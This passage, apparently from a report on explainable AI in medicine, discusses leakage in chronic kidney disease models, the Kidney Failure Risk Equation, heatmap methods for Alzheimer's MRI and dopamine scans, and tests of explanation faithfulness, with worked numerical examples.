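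Consulting a specialist about the inputs can even make leakage worse. Jawad and colleagues consulted a nephrologist in Dhaka, who advised them to drop urine specific gravity because it has little clinical importance, although it had one of the strongest correlations with the diagnosis in their data. She would also have liked to add eGFR. The final six inputs were haemoglobin, creatinine, albumin, high blood pressure, age and diabetes. Her advice was sound and reflected how doctors recognise kidney disease, so it moved the model closer to the definition.

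### Present disease and future disease

A model can avoid repeating the definition of kidney disease by predicting something that hasn't happened yet. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, checked how many studies do this. They included 169 studies published from 2021 to 2026, found through the Scopus database. To count as predicting the future, a study needed an identifiable starting point, inputs available by then, a later kidney outcome, and a known period between the starting point and the outcome. Having "prediction" in the title or using a neural network designed for sequences was not enough.

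| What the model did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Recognised or staged disease already present | 122 |
| Predicted new disease in people without it | 17 |
| Predicted worsening in people who had it | 24 |
| Combined present and future tasks | 5 |
| Timing unclear | 1 |

So 46 of the 169 studies (27%) predicted future outcomes in at least part of their work. The 70 studies that used public benchmark datasets, including 60 that used the UCI data or a direct copy, only classified existing disease. High accuracy in 60 analyses of the same 400 people in the UCI data is much weaker evidence than high accuracy in 60 different groups of patients would be.

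Suleiman and colleagues describe several ways leakage can happen besides the use of defining inputs. Developers may include information recorded after the starting point, put different records of the same patient in both the training and test data, or fill in missing values before separating the two sets. Many articles lack the detail needed to rule these out, but Suleiman and colleagues don't claim that all the near-perfect results come from leakage.

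Only 16 of the 169 studies reported an explanation method. Five used SHAP alone, two used SHAP with LIME, one used a simpler ranking of inputs, and eight used other approaches, including models that people can read directly. None of the 16 tested its explanations thoroughly with clinicians. Two other studies compared their model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither had an explanation method. The count of 16 may be too low because the search covered one database, but the search would have had to miss many studies for the overall finding to change. The review's ratings of study quality do little to separate better work from worse, since the evaluation was rated at high risk of bias in 164 studies and unclear in the other five.

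Predicting a future outcome reduces this leakage but doesn't always eliminate it. In the Tawam Hospital data, the outcome was a lasting eGFR below 60. Someone who starts at 62 has to lose just over two points to reach it, while someone at 110 has to lose more than 50. eGFR may therefore rank first in an explanation partly because the outcome is defined by eGFR. A useful check is to compare the full model with one that uses only the starting eGFR. If the full model is barely better, the other features in its SHAP plot matter little. Suleiman and colleagues found only six studies that compared a new model with an established clinical score or baseline.

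### Testing on other patients

Developers can also test a model on patients from another hospital. Suleiman and colleagues counted 21 studies that did so, and performance often fell. One model used chest X-rays to predict loss of kidney function. Its C-index, a version of the AUC for events that happen at different times, fell from 0.903 at the original hospital to 0.851 elsewhere. The AUC of a model of worsening kidney disease fell from 0.93 to 0.85.

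This test is good at exposing spectrum bias and local quirks such as a clinic's code, but it can't be relied on to catch leakage from the definition. An eGFR below 60 means the same thing in every hospital, so a model that had learned only that threshold could pass the test everywhere.

Mumu, Hossain and Anzum (2026), in *An explainable machine learning framework for cross-dataset chronic kidney disease risk prediction*, tried to transfer models between two public datasets. They started with 200 patients from a Bangladeshi medical college. Islam and Akter (2023), in *Risk Factor Prediction of Chronic Kidney Disease*, list this dataset's columns, which include "grf", apparently a misspelling of GFR, and "stage", which doctors normally derive from GFR. Mumu and colleagues kept the ten inputs that the two datasets shared, which still included GFR and creatinine.

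The second dataset had 1,659 records from the data-sharing site Kaggle, 92% of them labelled as kidney disease. The researchers retrained each model on 165 of these records, only 13 of which came from people without the disease, and tested it on the other 1,494. They describe cloning the original model before retraining it. In scikit-learn, the software they used, cloning copies a model's settings and discards what it has learned. If they did this, the Bangladeshi patients' data affected the final model only through its settings, and the study provides little evidence about whether knowledge of kidney disease transfers.

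The model they selected had an accuracy of 91.97%. Among the test patients, 1,372 had kidney disease and 122 did not, so a program that always answered "kidney disease" would have scored 91.83%. The model classified two more patients correctly than that program would have. It correctly identified 7 of the 122 people without the disease and classified the other 115 as having it. Its AUC was 0.675, which is poor for a model that has GFR as an input. Thirteen people may have been too few to learn from, or the Kaggle labels may not follow the usual definition.

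A nephrologist who saw only a list of inputs headed by GFR and blood sugar would have no reason to suspect that the model gives nearly everyone the same answer. SHAP put fasting blood sugar, diastolic blood pressure and GFR among the most influential inputs. The researchers also measured permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the patients and records how much worse the model does. GFR came first, but shuffling it lowered the F-score by only 0.0041, and shuffling creatinine made the model slightly better. Mumu and colleagues write that the predictions are "grounded in clinically recognized markers", but their warning that this doesn't establish clinical validity and that the model is unsuitable for screening deserves more weight.

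### A formula for kidney failure

The Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses the same laboratory tests for a different purpose. It estimates the chance that someone who already has chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within a set period, usually two or five years. The short version has four inputs: age, sex, eGFR and the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine (ACR). It has the form

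$$\text{risk}=1-S_0^{\;\exp(b_1\,\text{age}+b_2\,\text{sex}+b_3\,\text{eGFR}+b_4\,\ln \text{ACR})}$$

where each input is the difference between the patient's value and an average one, the b's are fixed weights, and S₀ is an average patient's chance of getting through the period without kidney failure. Suppose S₀ is 0.95, so that the average patient's risk is 5%, and the weight on eGFR is such that each five-point drop multiplies the exponent by 1.7. A patient who is average except for an eGFR ten points lower has an exponent of 1.7 × 1.7, or 2.89. Her risk is 1 − 0.95^2.89, or about 14%. A clinician can repeat this calculation with a different eGFR and see exactly how the answer changes.

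eGFR and albumin are the inputs that cause leakage in a model of present disease. They cause much less here, because everyone in the calculation already has the diagnosis and the outcome comes later. Leakage is a relation between an input and a label, so nobody can find it by looking at the inputs alone. Some overlap remains, since doctors take eGFR into account when they decide to start dialysis.

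The nephrologist already knows all four inputs, as she did for the model at the start of this section, but she doesn't know how they combine into a risk over the next few years. That risk can affect what she does. *A validation study of the kidney failure risk equation* tested versions with four and eight inputs on people with advanced disease in the UK. It describes using the equation to tell patients their risk, arrange transplants before dialysis becomes necessary, and plan the surgery that prepares a blood vessel for dialysis. The study assessed calibration and clinical utility as well as ranking. Those checks are still needed when clinicians can read the formula, because a readable formula can give the wrong risk.

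### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for models of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model for every patient, it would be equivalent to the model, and the hospital could use it and discard the model. So the explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the clinician can't tell which ones. In her view, a hospital should not accept that risk in a serious decision if a readable model is as accurate. She thinks one often will be when the inputs have a clear meaning, because many datasets allow many different models with about the same accuracy, and some of those are likely to be simple.

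The first step of this argument is stronger against LIME, which approximates the model, than against SHAP, because a Shapley value can be exactly right about the quantity it measures. But a Shapley value leaves out most of what the model does, so a clinician cannot use it to work out how the prediction would change if the patient's eGFR were different.

Leakage is another reason to prefer readable models. A SHAP ranking can put eGFR at the top whether the model uses eGFR in a subtle way or only checks it against a threshold. If the developers had printed the model as a short table that gave nearly all its points for an eGFR below 60, a nephrologist would recognise the definition of the disease at once.

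For kidney disease, choosing a simpler model for its clarity seems to lose little accuracy, although the usual objection is that the loss would leave some patients with a wrong diagnosis. With the six inputs that Jawad and colleagues chose, logistic regression, a weighted sum that anyone can write down, was 97% accurate, compared with 98% for XGBoost. This doesn't settle the question, because almost any method does well on the UCI data. Suleiman and colleagues also cite comparisons on other data in which complex models improved only modestly on conventional regression, by amounts that depended on the patients and the outcome. A hospital can fit both kinds of model to its own data and measure the difference, without having to decide the question in general.

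People can also misinterpret a model whose formula they can read. In the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, greater age lowers the predicted risk, which seems odd for a disease that becomes more common with age. A likely reason, which the formula doesn't show, is that older patients more often die of something else before their kidneys fail.

Images raise a stronger objection, because a formula made of the points in an MRI scan would be unreadable even if it were short. Rudin responds by proposing neural networks that compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and base the diagnosis on the similarities. To understand the result, a clinician has to see what the two parts have in common. Developers could also put the volumes of the hippocampus and a few other regions into a formula. That would be readable, but it would miss any sign of disease that those volumes don't capture,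 and the software that outlines the hippocampus is often a neural network itself. Developers who want a model to use the whole scan usually train an ordinary neural network and try to explain it afterwards.

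## How heatmaps explain predictions from brain scans

To draw a heatmap, software needs an attribution for every point of the scan. Methods for calculating these attributions differ widely, but most use the network's inner structure, so a rough idea of how a network processes a scan helps in understanding them.

### From a scan to a probability

An MRI scan is a block of voxels, small cubes that each have a brightness. Most models for such scans are convolutional neural networks, which process the block in layers. The first layer has filters, typically blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. The network places a filter over 27 neighbouring voxels, multiplies each brightness by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Repeating this at every position produces a feature map, a block of numbers that are high wherever the scan fits the filter's pattern, such as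 an edge between dark fluid and brighter tissue. Pooling then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the highest number in each small group. The next layer applies its own filters to the shrunken maps, so after several layers a single number can depend on several centimetres of brain. The last layers combine these numbers into one score for Alzheimer's disease and one for health, and the softmax formula turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In our example, a probability of 0.74 means that the Alzheimer's score was about 1.05 higher than the healthy score. All the weights are learned during training, so people don't choose which patterns the filters detect.

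### Covering part of the scan

Occlusion is the simplest heatmap method. The software covers part of the scan with a uniform cube and runs the model again. If the predicted probability of the diagnosis falls from 0.74 to 0.52 when the cube covers the left hippocampus, that position gets an attribution of 0.22. The software then moves the cube and repeats the process until it has covered the whole brain, which can take thousands of runs.

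Occlusion can miss important regions. Suppose both hippocampi have shrunk and the model needs only one of them to recognise the disease. Covering either one alone barely changes the prediction, so neither appears on the heatmap. The result also depends on what fills the cube. Fluid is dark on the usual type of MRI scan (T1-weighted), so a black cube can resemble lost tissue and raise the predicted probability of disease.

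### Gradient maps

A voxel's gradient is the rate at which the score changes as that voxel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation calculates the gradients of all voxels in one backward pass through the network, so gradient maps are much faster to produce than occlusion maps.

A gradient shows where a small change would affect the score, which may not be where the score came from. In the kidney model from the discussion of LIME, risk rose with creatinine up to 150 and then stayed at 0.80. For a patient with a creatinine of 200, the gradient for creatinine is zero, even though creatinine is the reason for her high score. Guided backpropagation, a common variant, discards negative values on the way back through the network, which sharpens the maps but doesn't solve this problem.

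Integrated gradients do solve it, by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real scan:

$$\mathrm{IG}_p=(x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, x is the scan, x′ is the baseline and p is one voxel. For the kidney patient, a path from a creatinine of 70 to 200 includes the range where the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.80, so the method attributes the full 0.70 increase to creatinine. As with SHAP, the attribution depends on the baseline.

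XRAI adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of an image, which makes the map less speckled. *An Explainable Web-Based Diagnostic System for Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) applies it to a network that grades dementia from single MRI slices, and reports that the highlighted regions fit the known anatomy of the disease. The reported accuracy of 99.18% did not come from an independent test. The 33,984 slices included altered copies of a smaller set of originals, and the researchers divided them at random, so versions of the same slice could end up in both the training and test data. They also tested the network on the 6,400 originals, but it had learned from copies of those images.

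### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. The software measures how strongly each feature map affects the Alzheimer's score by averaging the score's gradient over the map's cells. It uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. For a flat image, the calculation is

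$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

where y is the Alzheimer's score, Aᵏ is feature map k, Z is the number of cells in it, αₖ is its weight, and L is the heatmap.

The heatmap is coarse because pooling has shrunk the feature maps by this stage. A standard ResNet, a widely used type of convolutional network, reduces a slice of 224 × 224 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7. Each cell covers about three centimetres of brain, which is wider than a hippocampus. The software stretches the grid back to full size and smooths it, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* that, in their earlier comparison, most methods gave similar-looking maps of Alzheimer's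 disease, but Grad-CAM lost much of the regional detail.

Replacing negative totals with zero removes evidence against the disease. Suppose that in one cell, a feature map for shrunken tissue contributes +1.0 to the total and another for healthy cortex contributes −1.6. The total of −0.6 becomes zero, so the cell stays blank, like a cell with no evidence either way. Computer-vision researchers designed Grad-CAM for photographs, where a region that counts against "dog" often shows another object. In a brain scan, a region that counts against Alzheimer's disease may be a well-preserved hippocampus, which a neurologist would want to know about.

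### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the Alzheimer's score and divides it among the voxels, working backwards one layer at a time. Each unit passes its portion of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The version that Dyrba and colleagues used for most of their network has the rule

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,w^{+}_{jk}}{\sum_{i}a_i\,w^{+}_{ik}}\,R_k$$

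where R is relevance, a is a unit's activity, and w⁺ is the weight of a connection, counted as zero if it is negative. Unit j receives relevance from every unit k in the next layer that it feeds into.

For example, a unit with a relevance of 0.90 might have two inputs with activities of 2 and 1, each connected to it with a weight of 0.3. The inputs contributed 0.6 and 0.3, so they receive relevances of 0.60 and 0.30. The software continues in this way until it reaches the voxels. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the attributions in the heatmap add up to the score.

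If the weaker input's connection has a weight of −0.3 instead, that input lowers the unit's activity. The rule above leaves it out and gives all 0.90 to the other input. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general rule, in which a setting called β controls how much inhibition counts. Setting β to 0 gives the rule above. With β at 1, the input that raised the activity gets 1.80 and the one that lowered it gets −0.90, which still add up to 0.90. Böhle and colleagues preferred 0 because higher values can hide a small diseased area surrounded by healthy tissue. But with β at 0, evidence of health disappears from the map, as it does with Grad-CAM.

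Under this rule, a voxel with a value of zero also gets no relevance, because it added nothing to the sums in the first layer. If lost tissue has left a black gap and that gap raised the score, the relevance goes to the brighter voxels around it, unless the developers use a special rule for the first layer.

### Early heatmaps of Alzheimer's disease

Böhle and colleagues trained a three-dimensional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American research project whose data many such studies use. The network correctly classified 88% of 172 test scans, which came from 30 patients and 30 healthy people. The article's totals for the whole dataset are inconsistent.

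To see which regions mattered, the researchers added up the relevance in each region of a brain atlas. Large regions had higher totals because of their size, so the researchers also divided each total by the region's volume and, separately, by the average for healthy people. Temporal lobe regions, including the hippocampus and the neighboring amygdala, were prominent in these rankings, which agrees with earlier research on where the disease shrinks the brain. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more relevance there, with a correlation of −0.56. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group this small.

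The relevance maps were also much brighter for patients than for healthy people, while the guided backpropagation maps looked similar in both groups. Böhle and colleagues count this in favour of relevance propagation, but the difference arises partly because the attributions add up to the Alzheimer's score, which is lower for healthy people. The correlation with hippocampal volume is better evidence, because it was measured only among patients the model had classified as ill.

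Dyrba and colleagues used a much larger sample, training their network on 663 ADNI participants and testing it on 1,655 others from a later phase of ADNI, an Australian study (AIBL) and a German one (DELCODE). They first adjusted the scans for age, sex, head size and the strength of the scanner's magnet. The relevance maps were brightest in the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, middle temporal gyrus and part of the cingulate cortex. In the German group, the correlation between hippocampal relevance and hippocampal volume was −0.87. It ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across ten networks trained on overlapping parts of the same data.

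They also compared the network with a much simpler test, the volume of the hippocampus. The table gives each method's AUC for distinguishing healthy people from those with Alzheimer's dementia and from those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI).

| Test group | Dementia, volume alone | Dementia, network | MCI, volume alone | MCI, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later ADNI phase | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.684 |
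| AIBL | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| DELCODE | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The network performed barely better than hippocampal volume alone. Together with the heatmaps, this suggests that it had learned mainly to detect a shrunken hippocampus. If so, a hospital could use the volume instead, which commercial radiology software already reports and any neurologist can interpret. Dyrba and colleagues acknowledge the limited benefit and see more promise in telling types of dementia apart, where clear criteria are often missing. That is reasonable, but the heatmaps would be harder to check there without an established marker like hippocampal volume.

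The same researchers tried a more realistic form of occlusion. They halved the amount of grey matter inside a 30-millimetre cube to imitate shrinkage, rather than covering part of the brain. The network's predicted probability of disease rose when they did this in regions that the relevance maps had highlighted. The total relevance was highest when the cube only touched the edge of such a region, so the network may respond more to thinning than to an even loss of volume. They ran this test on only one healthy person's scan because of the computing time it required.

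### Maps of individual patients

A heatmap is more useful to a neurologist if it shows how one patient's brain differs from another's than if it only shows that Alzheimer's disease affects the temporal lobe, which neurologists already know. In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) tested whether relevance maps, a kind of heatmap, contain information about such differences. They trained networks on scans from 854 people with dementia, mostly probable Alzheimer's disease, and 854 healthy people matched for age, sex and scanning site. The networks distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.908.

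The average heatmap of correctly identified patients had a correlation of 0.64 with a map that pools published findings on where dementia changes the brain. Any two brain maps will have something in common, so this figure needs a baseline. Heatmaps from a network trained to recognise sex had a correlation of 0.41 with the same pooled map, so only part of the agreement is specific to dementia.

The brightest regions were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus, which lies beside the hippocampus. The hippocampus was not among them, which surprised the researchers. They think the most likely reason is that the network's filters cover areas larger than a single region and that it may detect shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, so the heatmap can highlight areas next to the tissue that has changed. A neurologist who took the map literally could conclude that the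 model did not use the hippocampus.

Leonardsen and colleagues then applied the networks to 1,138 people who had MCI at their first visit, 304 of whom later developed dementia. They summarised each person's map with 64 numbers and tested whether these helped predict who would develop dementia within five years. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing. Adding the network's probability raised it to 0.889, and adding the 64 numbers raised it further to 0.903. Some of these numbers also correlated with scores on tests of language, reasoning and everyday functioning, even after the researchers adjusted for the probability. They tested more than a thousand such correlations and found 48 after correcting for the number of tests.

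The maps therefore contain some information about patients that the probability doesn't, though the researchers call the evidence modest. This doesn't show that the maps explain the probability correctly. A map is calculated from the scan, so it could help predict dementia just by preserving some of what the scan shows.

### Comparing methods and networks

Researchers often use only one method to produce heatmaps for dementia models. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* (Martin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods, including occlusion, SHAP, LIME and all those described above except XRAI. The study used two types of network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, trained on data from the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center.

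A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide. In each layer, every patch takes in information from the others. The network calculates attention weights, which add up to 1 for each patch, to set how much it takes from each one. Attention rollout multiplies these weights through the layers to produce a heatmap. Suppose the final output takes half its information from patch A and half from patch B. In the layer before, A took 0.8 of its information from a patch over the hippocampus, and B took 0.2. The heatmap value for the hippocampus patch is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5.

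Martin and colleagues suggest that vision transformers may be more transparent than convolutional networks because attention is part of how they work. This seems too generous, because an attention weight shows how much information moved between two patches, but not what the information was or whether it counted for or against the disease. Attention rollout gives the same map for the Alzheimer's score as for the healthy score. It also leaves out what the network computes from the information after it moves, so it is an approximation too.

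The best models that combined slices from three directions had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 81% for diagnosis. The heatmaps came from weaker models that each used one slice and had balanced accuracies between 66% and 79%. The brightest areas included the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), the hippocampus, the corpus callosum and the cingulate gyrus. Gradient-based methods gave similar maps, as expected, since they use much the same calculation.

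To compare the two types of network, the researchers took the brightest tenth of each average map and measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

X and Y are the sets of bright pixels in the two maps. When both sets are the same size, this is the share of pixels they have in common, so two random maps would score about 0.1. For slices that run from ear to ear and show both hippocampi, LIME scored 0.67 and backpropagation 0.64. LIME's score may be partly due to its large patches, which overlap more easily than scattered pixels. For slices that divide left from right, the maps overlapped little or not at all, whichever method was used. Grad-CAM maps generally overlapped little. The two networks may have relied on different parts of the brain to reach similar answers, or the methods may suit one type of network better than the other, and the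 maps alone can't show which.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps help predict which people with MCI will develop dementia. They reduced each person's map to its average brightness within the brain, which discards information about location, and gave this number to a second model along with age, sex, education, a genetic risk factor and a cognitive test score. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for 56 people, 31 of whom developed dementia. Guessing would score about 55%.

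| Information given to the second model | Score |
|---|---|
| Clinical information | 62.8% |
| Clinical information and heatmap brightness | 69.4% |
| Clinical information and the network's probability | 84.4% |
| All three | 86.1% |

Adding the heatmap to a model that already has the network's probability improves the results by less than two percentage points. Even this gain may be overstated, because these were the best results from many combinations of network and method, apparently selected by their scores on the same 56 people. In some combinations, the heatmap made the predictions worse.

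### What a heatmap leaves out

Böhle and colleagues point out that a heatmap shows which voxels contributed to a prediction, but not whether the reason was shrinkage or something else. Suppose the heatmap for our patient with a probability of 0.74 is bright over the left hippocampus. A neurologist will probably conclude that the model detected shrinkage there, but the model might have responded to the shape of the hippocampus, the brightness of the tissue or blurring caused by the patient moving. A heatmap also doesn't show combinations, such as when a pattern in the hippocampus counts as evidence only if another region looks a certain way.

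For example, the bright ventricles in Martin and colleagues' heatmaps could reflect either Alzheimer's disease or age. Ventricles enlarge as the brain shrinks, which happens in both Alzheimer's and normal ageing. The patients in the training data were on average five years older than the healthy people (73.5 compared with 68.3), so a network could have improved its score by estimating age. Martin and colleagues warn of this, and add that the same regions would probably appear even if the groups were of equal age.

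The display can also mislead. Martin and colleagues kept only the brightest tenth of each map and scaled the colours to that map's highest value. This is common practice, but it can make the map for a patient with a probability of 0.05 look as bright as one for a patient with a probability of 0.95. Böhle and colleagues avoided this problem by using one colour scale for everyone, based on the average patient.

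A heatmap also doesn't show whether the model is right. In Leonardsen and colleagues' study, the model misclassified some people with dementia as healthy, and their heatmaps looked the same as those of healthy people. In Böhle and colleagues' study, the heatmaps of healthy people whom the model classified as ill showed relevance in generally the same areas as those of patients, though less of it.

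### Dopamine scans for Parkinson's disease

Heatmaps are easier to check on the dopamine transporter scans that help diagnose Parkinson's disease. Because many people with movement disorders find it hard to lie still for such a long scan, Othmani, Coste and colleagues (2025) developed a convolutional network to predict the result from the first image (*Prediction of 123I-FP-CIT SPECT Results from First Acquired Projections Using Artificial Intelligence*).

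The patient receives a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine nerve endings, most of which are in the striatum, a pair of structures deep in the brain. According to the review *Mining imaging and clinical data with machine learning approaches*, reduced uptake of the tracer there helps confirm Parkinson's disease and rule out movement problems caused by drugs. Clinicians can also measure the uptake as a ratio, which is (4 − 1)/1, or 3, if the striatum is four times as bright as the background, and 1 if it is twice as bright.

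In some tracer scans, a reader knows in advance where the heatmap should be bright and can compare it with a measurement from the same scan. The scan's own brightness also has a fairly definite meaning, because it shows how much tracer has collected at each point. In an MRI scan for Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, the relevant changes can be spread over much of the brain and differ between patients, and some also occur in healthy old age, so there is no agreed map of where an individual patient's heatmap should be bright.

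In *Data-driven identification of diagnostically useful extrastriatal signal in dopamine transporter SPECT*, Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021) used 1,306 dopamine transporter SPECT scans that an experienced reader had classified as showing normal or reduced uptake in the striatum. They trained a three-dimensional network on 1,006 of them, giving one version the full scan and another only the striatum. In *Explainable AI to improve acceptance of convolutional neural networks*, the same team applied relevance propagation to scans of patients with an uncertain diagnosis.

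A heatmap is particularly easy to check on the larger dataset, because the network was learning to reproduce a judgement about the striatum. If the map were dark there, that would be a clear sign of a problem. But clinicians learn little from a map that is bright there, since they have already looked at the striatum to classify the scan. Kidney models that use eGFR have the same weakness.

Nazari and colleagues were more interested in the rest of the brain and reported useful signal outside the striatum. This finding could be new to a clinician, but it is much harder to check. Some of the signal could come from the background that scan readers use to judge the striatum's brightness. And because the labels describe uptake in the striatum, a network trained on them can learn only which other changes accompany a loss of that uptake. To find out whether those changes help diagnose Parkinson's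 disease, researchers would need labels from another source, such as the diagnosis after several years of follow-up.

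## Faithfulness, or whether the explanation describes the model

A heatmap that is bright over the striatum looks right to a neurologist, but the network may have relied on something else. An explanation is harder to check than a diagnosis. If the kidney model gives a patient a 0.81 probability of disease, a nephrologist can repeat the tests three months later and find out whether the patient has it. But no later test of the patient shows whether the model reached 0.81 because of creatinine.

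A model's developers can print every weight and every intermediate result, but they have no correct short summary of those numbers to compare the explanation with. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) conclude that no post-hoc explanation of a single prediction is fully faithful, so the remaining question is how unfaithful it is. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue, much as Rudin does, that a simplified stand-in for a model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Requiring full faithfulness seems too strict for a hospital. If a nephrologist wants to know whether the model used the kidney clinic's code, the explanation only has to be right about that point, and someone can test it.

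Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that an odd explanation is also ambiguous. If a heatmap for Alzheimer's disease is brightest at the edge of the brain, the explanation method may have gone wrong, or the network may have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the blurring caused by a patient moving. The hospital should discard the heatmap in the first case and the model in the second. Researchers have several tests for telling these cases apart, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the tests use non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

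### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

If an explanation identifies the inputs that produced a prediction, removing those inputs should change the prediction more than removing others. Suppose the MRI model gives a probability of 0.74, and the software blacks out the 5% of the brain that is brightest on the heatmap. The probability drops by 0.43, to 0.31. The software then blacks out a random 5% of the brain 100 times, in pieces of the same shape. If the average drop is only 0.08, the regions brightest on the heatmap affect the prediction more than most.

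Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when researchers remove the top inputs. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those inputs. If the probability is still 0.68 with 95% of the brain scan blacked out, the remaining 5% is nearly enough for the prediction.

These measures can conflict when inputs overlap. The invented kidney model with creatinine, an exact copy of it labelled eGFR, and haemoglobin gave a risk of 0.80. Removing inputs has the following effects:

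| Inputs removed | Prediction | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.80 | 0 |
| eGFR | 0.80 | 0 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Creatinine and eGFR | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine and haemoglobin | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| eGFR and haemoglobin | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An explanation's score can depend on how many inputs the test removes, a setting that has nothing to do with the model. Take an explanation that ranks creatinine first, eGFR second and haemoglobin third. It does badly if the test removes only creatinine, because the prediction doesn't fall at all, while removing one input at random lowers it by 0.10 on average. The same explanation does well if the test removes both creatinine and eGFR, which lowers the prediction by 0.60, compared with an average of 0.40 for two inputs chosen at random.

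A network trained on whole brains has never processed a scan with black holes in it, so its output for one can be unpredictable. The fall of 0.43 may therefore reflect both the lost information and a reaction to the hole itself. Random holes of the same shape correct for this only if the network reacts to a hole in the same way everywhere. As with occlusion, the network can also mistake a black hole for lost tissue and raise the probability, and the test would then count a correct heatmap as wrong.

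Researchers have tried more realistic replacements. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a swap test in which Nigri and colleagues replaced a patch of the patient's scan with the same patch from a reference scan. The swap is possible because software has already aligned the brains, though the patches may not join smoothly. Another option is to retrain the model without the deleted inputs, so that the test data resemble its training data. But retraining produces a different model. Without creatinine, it can learn to use eGFR instead, and its accuracy then shows what information the data contain, which may differ from what the original model used.

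Some tests also favour particular methods. For example, a test that covers regions of a scan nearly repeats the occlusion method. Another common test checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to add up pass this test trivially. An explanation that attributed a patient's entire rise in risk to blood sodium would also pass.

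### Inputs that help without being signs of disease

Deletion tests also reward explanations for naming inputs unrelated to the disease. Suppose a laboratory's machine reads creatinine too high by an amount that changes daily, and a control sample shows the size of the error. If a patient's result is 140 on a day when the machine reads 20 too high, a good model subtracts 20 and uses 120. The control result contains no information about anyone's kidneys, but deleting it makes the predictions worse. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

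*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), from Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin, lists many popular attribution methods that give weight to suppressors, along with pixel flipping, a deletion test for images. The group considers this a fault because a clinician could mistake the control sample for a sign of disease, or wrongly reject a good model for using it. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that faithfulness measures are unsuitable for judging whether a method can detect shortcuts.

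But the model did use the control sample, so an explanation that names it is faithful by this report's definition. The disagreement is about what an explanation is for. An engineer checking the model needs to know about the control sample, while a clinician looking for signs of disease would be better off if the explanation left it out or included a note on what it does.

### Scrambling the model

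In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests that don't require anyone to know the right explanation. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, which erases whatever it had learned about Alzheimer's disease. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't have reflected what the network had learned. The second shuffles the diagnoses in the training data and retrains the network. The scans then have no real relation to their labels, so the heatmaps should change in this test too.

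A heatmap can look much the same after the model's weights are scrambled because a brain scan has strong edges. Some methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of the scan, or discard negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, and the result may outline the folds and ventricles whatever the weights are. A reader can easily mistake this anatomical outline for a medical finding. Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, credit Adebayo and colleagues with showing that people can't judge heatmaps reliably by eye.

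The tests can rule out a method, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour. It shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, and a meaningless pattern calculated from the weights would also pass. Some similarity between explanations from trained and randomised models is also normal, because even random filters respond to edges.

### Planting a known signal

Researchers can better judge an explanation if they decide in advance where the useful information in an image will be. For *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) took MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, modelled on the bright spots common in ageing brains. The network had to classify each slice by whether its lesions were all round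 or all irregular, which was the only difference between the two groups.

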